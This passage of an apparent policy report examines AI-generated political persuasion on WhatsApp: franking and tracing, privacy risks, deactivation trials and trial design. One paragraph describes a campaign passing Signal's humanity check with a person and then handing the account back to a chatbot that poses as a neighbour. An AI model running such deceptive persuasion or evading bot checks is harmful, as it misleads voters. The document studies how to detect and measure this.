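Tracing is most accurate for people who take no precautions, such as an ordinary user who writes an angry message from her own phone. A professional propagandist can easily stay hidden by having other people send the messages.

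### Which AI persuasion gets reported

Many people see a mass-shared item and might report it, and a single franked report gives the company a verified copy. Franking then identifies an ordinary forwarder, so tracing can help show where the item came from. But the copy may be more valuable than the sender's name, because fact-checkers can use it to warn other people.

For individually written variants, franking is usually enough, because the campaign's own account sends each message directly and there is no forwarding chain to trace. Reports about different messages can also count against the same account. If an account writes to 100 strangers and each has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, that falls to about 10 percent. The company can combine these reports with the behavioural signals it already uses for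 bans.

Conversational persuasion is harder to catch through reports, because people have to suspect something before they report it. Even people who know they have been wronged often don't report it. Research cited by Wang and colleagues found that 47 percent of people who had experienced harassment chose not to report it, and many prefer to block or mute the person. A voter who thinks he is chatting with a friendly neighbour about the council election has no reason to report the conversation, so a more convincing bot should receive fewer reports.

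Even a perfect transcript would not prove that a machine wrote the messages. Moderators could learn more by comparing reports from several voters who heard the same life story from different "neighbours". According to Wang and colleagues, Signal uses a simpler method, triggering a "humanity check" after multiple reports against an account. This suits the problem because the company doesn't need to judge the conversation. However, a campaign can have a person pass the check and then hand the account back to the bot.

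### What happens to anonymity

Franking barely changes how much the report button reduces privacy. The server handles an extra code with each message, but the company cannot open it until someone in the chat provides the key.

Tracing exposes people who never wrote to the person who reports the message. Suppose a nurse photographs a memo that shows her hospital is hiding deaths, and sends it to three friends. If each person forwards it to three more, 120 people have received it after four steps. If each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, there is an 11 percent chance that someone's report exposes her. With 10,000 recipients, exposure is almost certain. With franking alone, a hospital manager who received the memo could prove only who had sent it to him.

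She could not refuse to be traced without leaving the app, since a tag that users could remove would be useless against propagandists. She also wouldn't know she had been traced, because the tracing happens on the company's servers. The cryptography doesn't check whether a reported message is a deepfake or a true account of a hospital's failures. Which reported messages are traced depends on the company's policy and the orders it receives, and these can change without any change to the app.

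A threshold of 100 complaints would probably stop individual readers from tracing a photograph to the woman who first sent it, but it wouldn't stop a ministry that could file 100 complaints from its own phones. Her friends could protect her by saving the photograph and sending it as a new message, but the tracing would then lead to them.

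## Testing whether an intervention changed exposure or belief

Capping forwards, banning accounts or tracing a message's origin protects voters only if it changes what they see or believe. Companies mostly publish counts of their own actions, such as accounts banned, which don't measure either change. An evaluation has to measure whether fewer messages were sent, fewer people saw them, fewer people were persuaded and less harm resulted, because the effect can shrink at each step.

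### From sending to harm

If a lower forwarding cap cuts forwards of a political video by a quarter, total sending falls by less, because some users get around the cap. Exposure falls by even less, because someone who would have received the video from four relatives may now get it from three and still see it. Many of the people who never see it would have disbelieved it or already agreed with it, and few of the rest would have voted differently.

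| Link | Visible without reading chats | What else an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer messages sent | The company's counts of messages and forwards | Donated messages, to tell which were false or AI-made |
| Fewer people exposed | The company's counts of deliveries | Donated messages, or surveys asking what people saw |
| Fewer people persuaded | Nothing | Surveys |
| Less harm | Public records, such as police reports or turnout | Evidence that messages caused the harm |

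WhatsApp's reported reductions in forwarding concern only the top row. The bottom row is hard to measure because the worst harms are rare. If a region had twelve mob attacks in the months before a cap and six in the months after, the drop could easily be due to chance. A difference at least that large would arise about one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed. Most evaluations therefore have to concentrate on exposure and belief.

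### Three weeks without WhatsApp media

The best test of both exposure and belief comes from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid WhatsApp users to turn off automatic downloads of pictures, videos and audio for three weeks and not to open any manually. They still received text messages. A control group gave up media for only three days. Participants sent in weekly screenshots of WhatsApp's storage page, which showed how much media the phone had downloaded but not what was in it.

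The team's 2023 presentation, *The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes*, reports that the researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements and invited 1,135 people, of whom 773 enrolled and 732 finished. A few days after the vote, participants saw four true headlines and four false rumours, and said which they had come across and which they believed. One rumour was that the authorities would annul the ballot of anyone who voted only in the presidential race.

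People who had given up media recalled fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 35th percentile. They also recalled fewer of the true headlines, but that drop was considerably smaller. They were no better at telling which headlines were true, and their political polarisation and well-being did not detectably change.

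The trial was small for such a question, and the 2023 presentation describes it as "unable to detect small to moderate effects" on attitudes. If the two groups were equal in size, the standard error of the difference between them was about 0.07 standard deviations before statistical adjustment. A real effect of 0.1 standard deviations would then have reached statistical significance only about a quarter of the time.

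The average may also hide opposite effects. People who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received any became worse. Perhaps the second group lost the little accurate news they got there. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, 2024) makes clear that the team had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is more a reason to run another trial than a basis for policy.

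### The same test in three countries

A larger version of the trial ran in 2024, before national elections in India and South Africa and local elections in Brazil. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* describes two four-week treatments. Some participants avoided media, as in the first trial, and others limited their use of WhatsApp to 10 minutes a day. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) reports that 2,426 people enrolled and 2,220 remained at the end: 653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil.

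People encountered less misinformation, less uncivil political discussion and less political news. Their accuracy in judging headlines and their political attitudes did not change. This time they reported better well-being, particularly if they spent the saved time on offline activities.

This trial had about 1,100 people in each arm when all countries and treatments are pooled, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations. Its results make a large effect on the average user's beliefs within a month unlikely, but can't rule out a small one. Ventura (2025), in a presentation on the same trial, notes that Facebook experiments, such as removing reshared posts from people's feeds, also changed what people saw without changing their political attitudes.

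### What this means for measures that reduce exposure

A forwarding cap keeps far less content off a phone than switching off all media does, so its short-term effect on the average user's beliefs is probably too small for either trial to have detected. Suppose a cap stops one in five people from seeing an AI-written text that would have moved their opinion by seven points on a 100-point scale. The cap then prevents an average shift of 1.4 points across all users, or 0.05 standard deviations if opinions on the issue have a standard deviation of 28 points.

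An effect of that size can justify a forwarding cap, which reduces users' privacy only slightly. It is a much weaker argument for software that scans everyone's messages and reports the results. Anyone who proposes such software on the grounds that it would change what voters believe should first have to show that it would.

Reducing exposure could still have a larger effect than it did in the Brazilian trial. Three weeks may be too short to undo beliefs that years of messages have built up, and the participants' relatives kept watching the videos and could talk about them. A cap for everyone would reach those relatives too, and would slow a rumour before it got to the participants. Giving up media also removed true news, which may have cancelled some of the benefit, whereas a measure aimed at fakes would leave that news in place. The trials also tested little AI-generated content. The first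 predated today's image and video generators, and AI-made images were still rare in Uttar Pradesh's WhatsApp groups during the second.

Adding exposure can also persuade some people even where removing it has no measurable effect on the average user. In *The Effect of Social Media on Voters* (Carney, 2023), party WhatsApp groups persuaded some people, mainly those who had not yet taken a side.

### Assigning groups or regions instead of people

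A better trial would assign people who message each other to the same group. If WhatsApp gave a lower forwarding cap to a random half of its users, the other half would also receive fewer forwards, because many of their contacts would have the lower cap. The two halves would look alike even if the cap worked well.

Assigning whole chat groups to treatment or control reduces spillover between the two arms, but the average data donor in the Indian WhatsApp Explorer pilot belonged to 16 groups, so one person could easily have groups in both arms. Assigning districts, or clusters of groups that share many members, would separate people better. WhatsApp could identify these clusters from its membership records.

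It could also release a new feature in stages, with the order of the regions chosen by lottery. Say that 40 percent of people in every region recall a set of false rumours. After the first regions get the feature, recall there falls to 30 percent, while in the regions still waiting it rises to 44 percent because the election is approaching. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

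(30 − 40) − (44 − 40) = −14 percentage points

A simple before-and-after comparison would have given only −10. The lottery matters because a company choosing for itself might start where it expects the fewest problems. Every region eventually gets the feature, so the main drawback of a staged release for the company is some delay.

### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, a trial with individual assignment needs:

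people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

For the effect of 0.05 in the example above, this is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per arm. An effect half as large would require four times as many people.

Assigning whole groups raises the number, because people in the same group tend to give similar answers and each extra member adds less information. The formula for individuals has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed in each group and ρ is the intra-group correlation, a measure of how alike their answers are. With ρ at 0.05:

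| People surveyed per group | Multiplier | People per arm | Groups per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 7,800 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 12,200 | 610 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 37,300 | 370 |

Evaluators need to survey fewer people in small groups, and small groups are common. *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, by WhatsApp vice-president Daniels, reported that most WhatsApp groups in Brazil had about six members. But the median group in the Indian donation pilot had 104 members, and political material probably spreads mostly through large groups. In a large group, an evaluator can survey 20 members instead of all of them.

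When a trial randomizes whole regions, the number of regions matters more than the number of people interviewed. If the correlation within regions (ρ) is only 0.01 but each arm has just ten regions, even an unlimited number of interviews gives no more information than 1,000 independent people per arm. Such a trial could not reliably detect an effect below about 0.13 standard deviations. Surveying the same people before the intervention helps, because researchers can use the earlier answers to adjust for some of the stable differences between regions.

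If people dropped out at the same rate as in the three-country trial, a study needing 12,200 people per arm would have to enrol about 13,300 per arm, or 26,600 in all. In India and South Africa, Ventura's team paid participants up to $15 for surveys and screenshots, plus $45 if they successfully cut their use. At those rates, the payments would total about $1 million. If WhatsApp changed the app itself, nobody would need to be paid to comply, and the total would fall to about $400,000, which Meta could afford but most universities would find difficult.

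Researchers have run experiments of roughly this size inside a messaging app. *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2024) tested ways to discourage 15,292 Facebook Messenger users from sharing misinformation. It spread participants over 40 combinations of treatments and then assigned more people to those that were working. But it measured what people intended to share, which is easier to collect than their beliefs weeks later. By contrast, *Do WhatsApp news channels help users navigate the information environment?* (Mont'Alverne, Rossini and Kalogeropoulos, 2026) had 601 participants, enough to detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations if they formed two equal groups.

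### Sending test messages with consent

Researchers will learn little about AI-generated persuasion, even from a very large trial, if participants rarely see any. They can avoid this problem by sending harmless test messages to people who have agreed to receive them.

To study a mass-shared item, researchers might make an AI-generated video with accurate but little-known advice about storing rice, and post it in 1,200 consenting groups, half of them with a lower forwarding cap. Giving each group a slightly different version would let them trace where a copy came from. Follow-up surveys could ask who had seen the video and who remembered the advice. The surveys should include a few invented items, because people sometimes claim to recognise things they have never seen. People who have spent three weeks avoiding videos may also assume that they missed the rumours, which could exaggerate a fall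 in recall.

Participants could forward such a message to friends who never consented to the study, so it has to be true and harmless. Few people will forward advice about rice as eagerly as a minister's apparent confession, so a trial of such messages might measure the effect of a cap quite well but still underestimate how fast a political fake spreads.

Chatbots are easier to test this way. Volunteers could agree to receive a message, at some point in the next two months, from a chatbot posing as a stranger and discussing an unimportant choice, such as the colour of a new bus shelter. Researchers would learn how many people reply, how many block the account, and whether a limit on unanswered messages reduces the number persuaded. The volunteers would be more alert than ordinary users, so they would probably reply less often. The results would still be better evidence than a paid survey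 in which everybody has to talk to the chatbot.

### Choosing the outcomes beforehand

An evaluator who measures twenty outcomes and reports only the best one will probably report an effect even if the intervention has none. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. Very preliminary results in Ventura's 2024 presentation showed no change in polarisation, except on identity-based prejudice in India. The later abstract reports no shift in political attitudes. An exception like this may be real, but it needs testing again as an outcome named in advance.

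In a registered report, a journal accepts a study's design before the researchers have results, so they have less reason to look for favourable ones. *Nature* has accepted in principle a registered report by Rathje, Asimovic and colleagues, *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, on a two-week reduction in social media use across 23 countries. It names four main outcomes (news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes to other groups, and well-being) and projects more than 8,000 participants. A trial of a messaging feature could similarly name recall of false rumours and accuracy of belief as its main outcomes, and treat everything else as exploratory. If WhatsApp ran the trial, registration would also make it harder for the company to withhold a disappointing result.

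### What researchers can obtain in 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to WhatsApp channels but not to private chats. On 26 January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp a "very large online platform" because its channels exceeded the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). Reuters reported that the channels averaged 51.7 million in the first half of 2025. The designation explicitly excludes private messaging. Meta had until mid-May to meet extra duties for channels, including assessing and reducing risks such as electoral manipulation.

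Article 40 of the act requires platforms of this size to give researchers access to data, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Researchers can apply for posts from WhatsApp channels through the Meta Content Library, and a French secure-data centre, CASD, reviews the applications, according to Meta. The library covers only channels that have a verified badge or at least 100 followers, and only their posts from the last 30 days (Meta's *Data dictionary*). A researcher who applies after an election probably can't get most of the campaign's posts. The library also can't show what happened to a video after a follower copied it into a family group.

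Researchers now have less access to data from open platforms. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, points out that X ended free research access in 2023 and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later, just as governments began requiring more interventions that need evaluating. In August 2026, the EU added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. An AI company, unlike WhatsApp, can see when a customer asks for a thousand versions of a campaign message, but it is unclear how much of that information researchers could obtain under rules written for search.

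For private chats, outsiders depend on surveys, data donations and whatever WhatsApp chooses to publish. The company could publish many statistics without exposing message content, including weekly counts of forwards by region and by how many times the message had already been forwarded, the distribution of group sizes, and the number of bans and reports by region. It has released such figures before, when Daniels disclosed that more than 90 percent of messages in Brazil were one-to-one.

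Counts can still identify people if they are detailed enough. A report of one highly forwarded message in a village of thirty users could reveal a good deal to the local police. WhatsApp could leave out any figure based on fewer than, say, 1,000 users and add a little random noise to the rest, which would hardly affect a comparison between regions. It should be more careful about counting copies of a particular file. A researcher could use that count to learn how many people a deepfake had reached, but a government could also use it to learn how quickly a leaked recording was spreading and whether its efforts to stop it were working.
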